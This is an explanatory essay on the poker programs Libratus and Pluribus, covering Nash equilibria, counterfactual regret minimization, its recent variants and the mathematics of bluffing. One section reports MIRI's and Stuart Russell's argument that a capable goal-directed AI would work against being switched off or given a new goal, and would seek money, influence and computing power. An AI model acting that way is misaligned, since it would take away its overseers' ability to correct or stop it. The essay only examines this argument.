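# Libratus, Pluribus and equilibrium computation in poker: strategic skill without open-ended goals

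## The game, the equilibrium and the question

Libratus and Pluribus are computer programs that have beaten leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built them. Libratus plays the two-player game, called heads-up, and won a match against four specialists in January 2017. Pluribus, which Facebook AI developed with Carnegie Mellon, followed in 2019 and plays the six-player game.

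Libratus computes a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this one is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Pluribus uses related methods at a six-player table, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this. Neither program learned by copying people, and neither depends on spotting an opponent's weaknesses. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm point out that the founding papers of game theory used poker as their illustration. They think the choice was natural, because no other popular game captures hidden information as well. A poker player has to act without knowing what the opponent holds, whereas a chess player sees the whole position.

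### The rules

A *hand* is one complete game, from the deal until somebody takes the pot. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes, in an appendix, the standard format researchers use for the two-player game. Each player starts with 20,000 chips. One has to put 100 chips into the pot (the big blind) and the other 50 (the small blind). Without these forced bets, a player could wait for a pair of aces without losing any chips.

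Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Then three shared cards go face up on the table and the players bet again. They bet a third time after a fourth shared card and a last time after a fifth. Players call the four rounds preflop, flop, turn and river.

A player whose turn it is can fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the pot. Calling matches what the opponent has put in; if the amounts are already equal, this costs nothing and is known as a check. Raising puts in more, and "no-limit" means that a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack. If nobody folds, the players compare cards after the last round. Each makes the best five-card hand they can from their two private cards and the five shared cards, and the better hand wins. Many hands end earlier with a fold. A player with hopeless cards can therefore win the pot if the opponent folds to a bet, which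 makes bluffing possible.

In the research format, the players swap blinds after every hand, so each spends half the match in each seat. Both also start every hand with 20,000 chips, regardless of earlier results. In an ordinary cash game, a player who has won a lot can put more at risk in later hands, but here winnings only add to the score. Resetting the stacks makes each hand an independent event, as *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) notes of its own test of poker programs.

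### Information sets, strategies and equilibrium

Suppose a player has two kings before the flop. The opponent could have any of the 1,225 pairs that the other fifty cards allow, so the game could be in any of 1,225 states, and the player cannot tell which. An *information set* consists of all the game states that a player cannot tell apart when making a decision. The player has to treat every state in it alike, because nobody could follow a rule such as "raise if the opponent has queens, fold if the opponent has aces" without seeing the opponent's cards. In chess every information set contains a single state, so the concept is not needed.

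A *strategy* is a rule that gives, for every information set, a probability for each available action. With two kings against a raise, it might prescribe raising again 80% of the time and calling 20% of the time (illustrative numbers). The rule has to cover every situation that could arise, including those that never do, so a full strategy for heads-up no-limit hold'em is vast. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), puts the number of decision points at 10<sup>161</sup>.

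Two-player poker is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. It is no longer zero-sum if a casino takes a fee from each pot, but the research format has no fee. Rock-paper-scissors is also zero-sum, and it is small enough to show what an equilibrium is. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in which both players choose each option with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who does that, rock wins, loses and ties equally often, so its average payoff is zero. The same is true of paper, scissors and any mixture of the three, so neither player can gain by changing.

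Now let one player lean towards rock, choosing it half the time and the other two a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter (to scissors) and ties the rest, for an average profit of 1/4 per round. That figure is the leaning player's *exploitability*: how much more a strategy loses against a worst-case opponent than an exact equilibrium strategy would. Brown and Sandholm write it as

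$$\text{exp}(\sigma_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i)),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium and $BR(\sigma_i)$ is the *best response*, the strategy that does best against $\sigma_i$. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0.

Exploitability is a worst-case measure that assumes the opponent knows the strategy completely, so it does not predict the result against an actual person. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock can win for years if no opponent notices.

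### Why an equilibrium strategy does not lose, and how it wins

In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy comes with a guarantee, and the argument for it is short. Call the two seats One and Two, and let $v$ be what seat One wins on average when both players follow the equilibrium. Seat Two then wins $-v$. By the definition of an equilibrium, the player in seat Two cannot improve on $-v$ by switching to some other strategy while seat One stays put. But the game is zero-sum, so anything seat Two fails to gain, seat One fails to lose. The equilibrium strategy for seat One therefore earns at least $v$ against everybody:

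$$u_1(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2) \ge v \quad \text{for every } \sigma_2.$$

By the same reasoning, the equilibrium strategy for seat Two earns at least $-v$ on average. A player who uses the equilibrium strategies and plays half the hands in each seat therefore averages at least zero.

The argument depends on the players swapping seats, because $v$ need not be zero. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) proved in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer, who posts the small blind, has a significant advantage in the version of the game with fixed bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm also found an advantage in a simplified no-limit game with only two betting rounds, where the better seat wins about 0.037 big blinds per hand under perfect play. A player always in the worse seat would lose that much on average even with a flawless strategy.

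An equilibrium strategy does not need to be secret, because the inequality holds for every $\sigma_2$, including one that an opponent designed after studying $\sigma_1^*$. The player only has to hide their private cards and the outcome of each random choice.

The guarantee is also narrower than "unbeatable" suggests. It covers only average results, so a perfect player can still lose to bad cards, even over many nights. It applies only to two-player games and exact equilibria. A program that only approximates an equilibrium can lose, on average, up to its exploitability.

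This only establishes that the equilibrium player does not lose. In rock-paper-scissors it cannot do better, because the even mixture ties on average with every opponent. Poker is different because it offers so many ways to make mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that an equilibrium player would never take in that situation and that loses money against perfect play. A *frequency mistake* is taking an equilibrium action too often or too rarely. Rock-paper-scissors has no expected-value mistakes. Always playing rock is purely a frequency mistake, and the even mixture does not punish it.

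In poker, many mistakes lose money against an equilibrium strategy. According to the Libratus paper, a seven and a two of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a player should fold it immediately because any other action loses more on average. Someone who plays it anyway loses that extra money to an equilibrium opponent, who does not have to notice the error or change strategy in response. Brown and Sandholm write more generally that in a complicated game it may be hard even to tie with an equilibrium strategy, and that an opponent who chooses suboptimal actions will lose to it on average.

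This way of winning forgoes some profit. Against a person who always plays rock, the even mixture earns nothing on average, while paper would win every round. *Opponent exploitation* means departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes, but it makes the exploiter exploitable too. The rock player may be expecting the switch to paper and respond with scissors.

### Units

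Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, or *mbb/game* (milli big blinds per game, where a "game" is one hand). Poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands, or *bb/100*. Ten mbb/game equals 1 bb/100.

*DeepStack* (2017), the paper on a rival poker program, calculates that a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb/game, 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind. Provost and colleagues put the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100, or 50 mbb/game. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is five chips a hand from a stack of 20,000. Edges in poker are small compared with the variation due to luck, so serious matches run to tens of thousands of hands.

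### The question

These programs bear on an argument about advanced AI. Its best-known proponents work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. MIRI's *The Problem* states the central premise, that solving problems which take a long time is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior." The reasoning is that plans keep going wrong, so finishing a long, difficult task takes both skill at foreseeing and working around obstacles and a disposition to keep going until the task is done. An earlier MIRI report, *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), makes the same claim about AI that could do hard, novel science, saying that its behaviour would be well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome.

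MIRI then argues that once a system is planning towards an outcome, its obstacles include people who get in the way, being switched off and being given a different goal. Money, influence and computing power help with almost any aim. On this argument, planning that began with an assigned task therefore tends to extend well beyond it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, writes in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task."

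MIRI says explicitly that goal-oriented behaviour does not require feelings or human-like desires. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does and changes its plans whenever something blocks them. MIRI claims that being goal-oriented is very close to necessary for a system that can reliably carry out long and complex tasks, but not that it is enough to make a system dangerous (Stockfish is plainly not a superintelligence).

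A poker program is arguably a more demanding example than a chess program, because poker, unlike chess, involves hidden information. A poker player has to manage what opponents can infer and sometimes bet heavily on worthless cards, while those opponents look for patterns in the betting. In a human being, we would describe much of this as deceit in the service of a plan. Poker also resembles the situations that people worry about more closely than chess does. Brown and Sandholm list negotiation, cybersecurity and military applications among the areas where hidden information is pervasive. The programs are also easier to inspect than most modern AI, because Brown and Sandholm designed the algorithms by hand and published descriptions of them. Readers can therefore examine what Libratus computes to judge whether it plans towards outcomes.

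The question requires two terms, because the argument makes two claims and a person could accept one without the other. The first, *outcome-steering*, is choosing actions because of a prediction that they will bring about a preferred state of the world. A navigation program that compares predicted arrival times and picks the earliest route is steering. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill is not, however reliably it gets there, because no prediction is involved. The most important part of the definition is that the prediction leads to the choice, so a program that did all its predicting in advance and only looked up the answers during play would be harder to classify than either example.

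An *open-ended goal* is a preference about the world with no built-in limit of domain, time or amount. "Get this parcel to Leeds by noon" is limited in all three ways, since it concerns one parcel, expires at noon and is fully met once the parcel arrives. "Make the delivery company as rich as possible" is open-ended because it could give a reason to act in any area of life, it never expires, and more money is always better. The navigation program steers towards an outcome to help deliver the parcel, but it has no open-ended goal.

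## Counterfactual regret minimization

Libratus and Pluribus both compute their strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (*CFR*), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). A computer plays the game against itself many times. After each game it works out what the other available actions would have earned and shifts probability towards those that would have done better. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

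### Regret matching on one decision

The rule for a single decision is called *regret matching*. The *regret* for an action is the money it would have earned minus the money the player actually earned.

Suppose you play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose 1. Rock has a regret of 0, because it is what you played. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better than losing, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won 1, so its regret is 2.

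Regret matching adds up these regrets over all rounds so far and plays each action with probability proportional to its total. Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random. Here the totals are 0, 1 and 2, so the player next chooses rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The player does not switch entirely to scissors, although it would have done best in the first round, because someone who always switched to the best action so far would be easy to predict and beat.

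### Why the average strategy matters

The new strategy is still poor. An opponent who always plays rock beats it two thirds of the time and loses to it a third of the time, for an average profit of 1/3 per round. If the opponent also uses regret matching, their regret for rock builds up and they play it more often. Paper then becomes attractive to the first player, scissors to the second, and so on. The two strategies can keep cycling for a long time, and the latest one may be badly lopsided whenever the computer stops.

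Averaging cancels these swings. In an extreme case, a player plays rock in the first round, paper in the second and scissors in the third. Each of those strategies has an exploitability of 1, but their average plays each move with equal probability and has an exploitability of 0.

The general argument is short. Let $\bar u$ be what player One has won per game, on average, over all the games so far, and let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the two players' average strategies. A player's *average regret* is how much more they would have won per game with the best single strategy, used throughout against the same sequence of opposing strategies. Suppose it is at most $\varepsilon$ for both players. Then no fixed strategy would have earned One more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ per game. But facing each of Two's past strategies in turn is worth the same, on average, as facing their average,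 so

$$\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) \le \bar u + \varepsilon.$$

Two has won $-\bar u$ per game, and the same reasoning from the other side of the table gives

$$\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon.$$

Player One's average strategy therefore earns at least $\bar u - \varepsilon$ against any strategy, and no strategy for Player One earns more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against Player Two's average strategy. So neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a pair of strategies a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

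The argument works only if One's winnings are exactly Two's losses. To see what goes wrong otherwise, imagine two friends who choose separately between a good café and a mediocre one. Each gets 2 points if they both go to the good café, 1 if they both go to the mediocre one, and nothing if they go to different cafés. Suppose they have alternated between the cafés, always together, and averaged 1.5 points each. Neither has any regret, because a friend who went to the good café every time while the other still alternated would have averaged only 1.

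Yet each friend's average strategy is a coin toss. If both toss separately, they average only 0.75, and either could average 1 by always going to the good café, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium. They lose the coordination that made the actual record so good. The same problem can occur in a zero-sum game with three players, because the example becomes zero-sum if a third person makes no choices and pays whatever the friends win. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that CFR's average strategy is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in six-player poker.

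### From one decision to a whole hand

A poker hand contains many decisions, and the value of each depends on how everyone plays afterwards. CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. Running regret matching once, with each complete strategy as a single action, would be impractical because the number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. The hard part is defining the regrets at each information set so that reducing them separately improves the strategy as a whole.

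The definition starts from the *counterfactual value* of an action:

$$v_i^{\sigma}(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h) \sum_{z} \pi^{\sigma}(ha, z)\, u_i(z).$$

Here $i$ is the player, $I$ is the information set, $a$ is the action and $\sigma$ denotes all players' current strategies. The first sum is over the game states $h$ in $I$, which in poker differ only in the opponent's cards. The second is over the possible endings $z$ of the hand. The player's payoff at $z$ is $u_i(z)$, and $\pi^{\sigma}(ha,z)$ is the probability of reaching $z$ from $h$ once the player has chosen $a$.

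The remaining factor, $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)$, is the probability that chance and the other players would bring the hand to $h$ if player $i$ always chose the actions leading there. The value is called counterfactual because of this hypothetical. Leaving out the player's own probabilities lets learning continue at information sets that the player rarely reaches, where, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the updates remain nonzero.

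The value of the information set under the current strategy is the average over actions, $v_i^{\sigma}(I) = \sum_a \sigma_i(I,a)\, v_i^{\sigma}(I,a)$, where $\sigma_i(I,a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$. Let $v_i^t$ stand for these values under the strategies from iteration $t$. The regret from that iteration is the difference between the two, and the cumulative regret after $T$ iterations is the sum:

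$$r_i^t(I,a) = v_i^t(I,a) - v_i^t(I), \qquad R_i^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i^t(I,a).$$

Let $R_i^{+}(I,a)$ be the cumulative regret, with zero in place of any negative total. Regret matching then sets the next strategy:

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{R_i^{+}(I,a)}{\sum_{a'} R_i^{+}(I,a')},$$

or equal probabilities if the denominator is zero.

Suppose that on the river the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets another 100. Ignoring the chips you have already put in, folding is worth 0 and calling either wins 200 or loses 100. Chance and the opponent's strategy lead to this point with probability 0.10 with the opponent holding a strong hand that beats yours, and with probability 0.04 with the opponent holding a weak hand that loses. Calling therefore has a counterfactual value of 0.10 × (−100) + 0.04 × 200 = −2. If you currently call half the time, the information set is worth −1, so the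 regret is −1 for calling and +1 for folding. If the opponent bet weak hands more often, raising the 0.04 to 0.06, calling would be worth +2 and the regrets would change signs.

The computer knows these probabilities because it plays both sides. They come from its own current strategy for the opponent's seat, not from observations of any real person.

To compute the average strategy at an information set, CFR weights each iteration's strategy by the probability that the player's own earlier actions in that iteration would lead there. If a player nearly always folded a hand before the flop in iteration 50, that iteration's river strategy for the hand hardly counts toward the average.

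### What the theorem guarantees

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret over the whole game is no greater than the sum of the average positive regrets at the separate information sets. If regret matching sets the strategy at each of them, then

$$\bar R_i^T \;\le\; \sum_{I} \frac{\max_a \max(R_i^T(I,a),\,0)}{T} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_i\, |\mathcal I_i|\, \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

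where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of the player's information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. The cumulative regret may go on growing, but no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the average falls towards zero. Together with the $2\varepsilon$ result, this means that the average strategies approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, provided that players never forget what they knew earlier in the hand.

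The bound on regret falls with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. This is a worst-case bound, and *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that regret-minimizing methods often do much better in practice.

CFR can do much better than its general bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues tested it on two-player limit hold'em, where every bet has a fixed size. They merged similar hands to shrink the game from about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states to 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>, with 57 million information sets, and ran 2 billion iterations in less than 14 days on four processors. For that run, the general formula gives a bound of more than a thousand times the largest possible swing in a hand, which guarantees nothing, though they mention a tighter bound specific to poker.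 The strategy they computed had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, or 2.2 mbb/game, since a small bet in limit hold'em equals the big blind.

That figure applies only within the smaller game. An opponent in real limit hold'em could also exploit the distinctions between hands that the merging had removed, and researchers could not yet calculate how much this would add to the strategy's losses.

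### One iteration of the Monte Carlo version

A full CFR iteration visits every state in the game. Libratus and Pluribus both used *Monte Carlo CFR*, which visits only a small random sample of states on each iteration. Brown and Sandholm describe the version used in Libratus.

The computer deals a hand at random and names one player the *traverser*. Whenever the traverser acts, the computer tries every available action and plays each one out to the end of the hand. Whenever the opponent acts, the computer draws a single action at random, using the probabilities in the opponent's current strategy. In the first game, no regrets have been recorded yet, so each player chooses uniformly at random.

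Suppose the traverser can fold, call or raise, and the current strategy gives each a probability of 1/3. The computer tries all three and gets −100 for folding, +50 for calling and +200 for raising (the opponent happened to fold to the raise). The average, weighted by the current probabilities, is 50. The computer subtracts this average from each result and adds the difference to that action's regret: −150 for folding, 0 for calling and +150 for raising. It then goes back to the traverser's previous decision and repeats the calculation there, using the 50 as the result of the action that led here. When it reaches the start of the hand, the other player becomes the traverser. Pluribus cycles through all six players in the same way.

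This update contains no factor for the probability of reaching the information set, because unlikely cards and opposing actions already appear less often in the sample. A single visit can be very misleading. After the hand above, the traverser would raise every time with those cards until further samples corrected the regrets. Over many games the errors average out, and with high probability the average regret still approaches zero.

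Much of the computation goes into actions that are obviously bad. Libratus skips actions with very negative regret most of the time, which Brown and Sandholm found made the computation three times faster. In Pluribus, after the first 200 minutes, 95% of iterations skip any action with a regret below −300,000,000, unless it is in the last betting round or ends the hand immediately. The other 5% include every action, so one that looked hopeless early on can recover if the strategies around it change. Pluribus also stops each action's regret from falling below −310,000,000 to make recovery easier.

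### What CFR needs and what it returns

CFR needs the rules of the game: how chance deals the cards, what each player can see, who acts when and which actions are legal. It also needs each player's payoff at every possible ending, which in poker is the number of chips won or lost. The Monte Carlo version also needs a simulator that can return to the same point in a hand and try a different action. This is easy for a program that holds the whole game in memory, but a person at a card table cannot do it.

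Counterfactual regret minimization does not need examples of good play, advice on which hands are strong, data about future opponents or instructions to bluff. It derives bets with weak hands from the regrets, as it does the rest of its strategy.

The result is a table with one row for each information set, listing the probability of each action there. The regrets form a second table, which is unnecessary once the computation is over. To play, a program finds the row that matches its cards and the betting so far, then picks an action at random according to the probabilities in that row. The payoffs came from the rules of poker, and whether maximizing them amounts to having a goal is a separate question.

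### CFR+ and Linear CFR

Plain CFR has a long memory. An action that did badly for the first million iterations may have built up a huge negative regret, and it must earn all of that back before regret matching gives it any probability at all. In *CFR+*, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, cumulative regret cannot fall below zero:

$$R_i^{T}(I,a) = \max\!\left(R_i^{T-1}(I,a) + r_i^{T}(I,a),\; 0\right).$$

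In CFR+, an action that starts doing well gets some probability straight away. CFR+ also updates the players one after the other and gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy.

*Linear CFR* applies that weighting to the regrets as well. Iteration $t$ gets weight $t$, so the first iteration's share of the total after $T$ iterations is

$$\frac{1}{1+2+\dots+T} = \frac{2}{T(T+1)},$$

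compared with $1/T$ in plain CFR. After 1,000 iterations that is about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000. The first iterations deserve little weight, because they measure each action against an opponent who is playing more or less at random.

Pluribus approximated linear weighting with little extra computation. For the first 400 minutes, the computer stopped every ten minutes and multiplied all the regrets and running averages by a fraction: 1/2 the first time, 2/3 the second, 3/4 the third and so on. After $n$ of these steps, the first ten minutes' results have shrunk to $1/(n+1)$ of their original size and the second ten minutes' to $2/(n+1)$, so the weights increase linearly from one ten-minute block to the next. Brown and Sandholm suspect that this made the computation about three times faster. They stopped the multiplications after 400 minutes because they took time and no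 longer helped much.

They also averaged strategies for Pluribus, even though they say that doing so has no theoretical benefit in a six-player game.

### The solution of limit hold'em

CFR+ made it possible to compute a strategy for the whole of heads-up limit hold'em without merging hands. Bowling and colleagues announced the result in 2015. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, so even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. They call the game "essentially solved". Nobody could detect so small a difference from an exact equilibrium by playing against the program. Zinkevich and colleagues had calculated that a player with an edge ten times as large would need over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

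The computation took about 900 core-years, spread over 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes how the work was divided. One computer handled the first two betting rounds, the trunk of the game tree, and others handled the branches. In each iteration, the trunk computer sent out the probabilities of reaching each branch and waited for the other computers to return the branches' values.

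Limit hold'em has about 10<sup>13</sup> distinct decision points. The no-limit game has so many more that no computer could go through its tree even once. Libratus and Pluribus had to apply CFR to much smaller versions of the game, and the theorem covers only the game the computer solves.

### CFR since 2025

Recent work has tried to remove three limits of the method: the size of the table, the time per iteration and the reliance on people to invent better update rules.

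A neural network can replace the table by estimating regrets for information sets that the computer has never visited. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with later refinements of CFR+. Their programs learn from one sampled line of play per game, so they do not need a simulator that can return to an earlier point. In most of the eight small test games, they approached equilibrium faster than earlier neural versions that also worked without such a simulator.

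Xu and colleagues also tried a larger game, a version of hold'em that ends after the flop. Their two programs won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand against a set of five scripted opponents, while the two earlier methods lost 7.8 and 2.0. Beating scripted players shows that the programs had learned to play sensibly, but it is much weaker evidence than low exploitability, which the researchers could not calculate for a game of that size.

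To speed up CFR, researchers have moved it from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Kim and Sandholm rewrote each iteration as a series of matrix operations. On their largest test game, a version of Battleship with 52 million states, their version ran 4,100 times faster than the C++ code in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games. On Kuhn poker, a toy game with 58 states, it was 360 times slower, because starting each operation on the GPU took longer than the arithmetic.

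OpenSpiel is an easy baseline to beat, however. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, report that Kim and Sandholm's program took longer per iteration than an optimized CPU program. Their own program works out a game's whole sequence of operations in advance, so the GPU can repeat it without new instructions. It ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's on the same GPU, and faster than the best CPU code on the larger games. Neither paper changes the update rule. Kim and Sandholm add that their method solves the same games sooner but does not necessarily make bigger games solvable.

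In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve the update rule itself. Their tool was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which the model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are carried forward. They started from CFR+, scored each version by the exploitability it reached on four small games, and then tested the best one on fourteen others. Compared with the established methods, it had the lowest exploitability on fifteen of the eighteen games. In three-player Leduc poker, another toy game, its exploitability fell below 0.001, although the method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with three players.

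The code it produced was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. The three that did were discounting negative regrets very quickly, predicting the next iteration's regrets, and leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy. Including those iterations typically raised exploitability on the unfamiliar games about a hundredfold. A simpler rule with just these three parts came first on fourteen of the eighteen games.

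Each test lasted only 1,000 iterations, so a rule that discards the first 500 may partly reflect that limit. The findings come from a single run of the search, on games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the new rules have no proof of convergence even for two players.

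## Why an equilibrium strategy bluffs

Counterfactual regret minimization produces bluffs without any instruction to bluff. The arithmetic behind a single bluff in no-limit hold'em depends on too many other decisions for anyone to follow, but a game with three cards is small enough to solve by hand. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn noted that people regarded bluffing as a psychological part of poker that mathematics could not analyze. He then found every optimal strategy for a three-card version of the game, now called Kuhn poker.

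### Kuhn poker

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each ante one chip and take one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 can check or bet one chip. After a bet, Player 2 calls or folds. After a check, Player 2 can check or bet one chip, and Player 1 calls or folds if there is a bet. The higher card wins unless somebody folds. The winner takes two chips from the loser if a bet was called, and one chip otherwise.

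Several decisions are easy. Nobody should fold the king to a bet or call a bet with the jack. Betting the queen gains nothing, because the opponent will fold the jack and call with the king. After a check, Player 2 should always bet the king, since Player 1 may call with the queen. Deciding whether to bet the jack is harder. It can't win a showdown, so Player 2 can only win with it by betting and getting Player 1 to fold.

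Suppose Player 1 has checked the queen and Player 2 bets. Player 2 was equally likely to get the king or the jack, and bets the king every time and the jack with probability $q$. Folding costs Player 1 one chip. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack. The two choices are worth the same when

$$\frac{1\cdot(-2) + q\cdot 2}{1+q} = -1,$$

which gives $q = 1/3$. Player 2 should bluff with the jack one time in three.

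No other rate can be part of an equilibrium. If Player 2 bluffed less often, Player 1 would do best to fold every queen, and then Player 2 would gain by bluffing with every jack. If Player 2 bluffed more often, Player 1 would do best to call with every queen. A bluff would then always lose two chips, while checking the jack loses only one, so Player 2 would gain by never bluffing.

A player who bluffs too rarely or too often can be exploited by an opponent who notices. At equilibrium, Player 2 wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If Player 2 never bluffs but otherwise keeps to the equilibrium strategy, an opponent playing the best response folds every queen to a bet, and Player 2 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If Player 2 instead bluffs with every jack, the loss rises to 1/6, because the opponent's best response is now to call with every queen and check every king to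 let Player 2 bluff.

Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies. In each, they bet the jack with some probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, and the king with probability $3\alpha$. This three-to-one ratio of king bets to jack bets makes Player 2 indifferent between calling and folding with the queen, by the same calculation as before. The strategies range from never betting first ($\alpha = 0$) to betting every king and a third of the jacks ($\alpha = 1/3$). After checking the queen, Player 1 calls a bet with probability $\alpha + 1/3$. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy, in which they call with the queen a third of the time.

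All of Player 1's equilibrium strategies lose 1/18 of a chip per hand. The sum is easiest when $\alpha = 0$:

- The jack always loses one chip.
- The queen loses one chip to the king. Against the jack, if Player 1 folds to bets, it wins one chip two thirds of the time and loses one the rest of the time. The average over both opposing cards is −1/3. (Calling would give the same average.)
- The king wins one chip from the queen. From the jack it wins one chip two thirds of the time and two chips when Player 2 bluffs, so its average is 7/6.

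The average of −1, −1/3 and 7/6 is −1/18. Kuhn thought the disadvantage plausibly came from having to act first.

Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing makes no profit on the hands where Player 2 bluffs. When Player 2 bets the jack, Player 1 calls two thirds of the time, so the bet loses two chips with probability 2/3 and wins one with probability 1/3. The average is −1, the same as checking. Bluffing helps when Player 2 has the king. Because some bets are bluffs, Player 1 can't safely fold every queen, so the king sometimes wins two chips instead of one. Brown and Sandholm, writing about Libratus, make the general point that an action's value depends on the probability of playing it. In chess, by contrast, a good move stays good however often a player makes it.

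### Any bet into any pot

The same reasoning works for larger bets. *The Endgame in Poker*, by the professional poker player Chris Ferguson and the mathematician Tom Ferguson, analyses a last-round bet in which one player holds either a certain winner or a worthless hand. The method, which the paper calls the indifference principle, is to choose frequencies that give the opponent the same average result from either of the actions they are mixing.

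Let the pot contain $P$ chips and let the bet be $B$. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the bets are bluffs. A defender who calls wins $P + B$ against a bluff and loses $B$ against a winner, while folding wins and loses nothing further. Calling and folding are equally good when

$$x(P+B) = (1-x)B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{B}{P+2B}.$$

Now let the defender call with probability $c$. A bettor with a worthless hand gets nothing by checking. Betting it wins $P$ if the defender folds and loses $B$ if the defender calls, so betting and checking are equally good when

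$$(1-c)P = cB, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{P}{P+B}.$$

| Size of the bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the defender calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Ten times the pot | 10/21 | 1/11 |

The bet in Kuhn poker, one chip into a two-chip pot, fits the first row of the table. One in four of Player 2's bets is a bluff with a jack, and Player 1 calls those bluffs two thirds of the time.

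The formula for $x$ gives the share of bluffs among the bets. How often a player should bluff with a given worthless hand also depends on the player's *range*, meaning the probability distribution over the hands the player could hold, given the play so far. If a fraction $w$ of the range is winners, the bettor should bet a worthless hand with probability

$$\frac{B}{P+B}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

At equilibrium, a player making a pot-sized bet bluffs with a worthless hand 1/6 of the time if a quarter of their range (the hands they could hold) wins, and 1/2 of the time if half of it does. If two thirds or more of the range wins, the bettor can bet every hand and the defender should always fold. How often to bluff with the same worthless hand against the same defender therefore depends on how many good hands the bettor could have had instead, which is why Pluribus has to balance its actions across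 all its possible hands during play.

Bluffing is even more common when there are more bets to come. Ferguson and Ferguson analyzed a game with two rounds and a pot-sized bet in each, where the cards dealt between rounds don't affect who wins. As long as no more than 4/9 of the bettor's hands are winners, 5/9 of the first-round bets are bluffs. If the defender calls, the bettor gives up on three fifths of these bluffs, so only 1/3 of the second-round bets are bluffs. The defender calls half the time in both rounds. The first bet can include so many bluffs because a defender who calls it may face another bet three times as large.

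These results assume that the defender can beat only a bluff. That assumption fails in Kuhn poker, where a player facing a bet may hold the king. Kuhn varied the ratio of bet to ante and found bluffing very sensitive to it. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, Player 1 never bluffs, although Player 2 still does. At twice the ante, there is an equilibrium with no bluffing. Player 1 always checks, so when Player 2 holds the jack, Player 1 holds the king half the time. By the formula for $c$, calling half the time is enough to make a bluff of that size unprofitable. Player 1 can therefore call with the king and fold every queen, and Player 2 still gains nothing by betting the jack.

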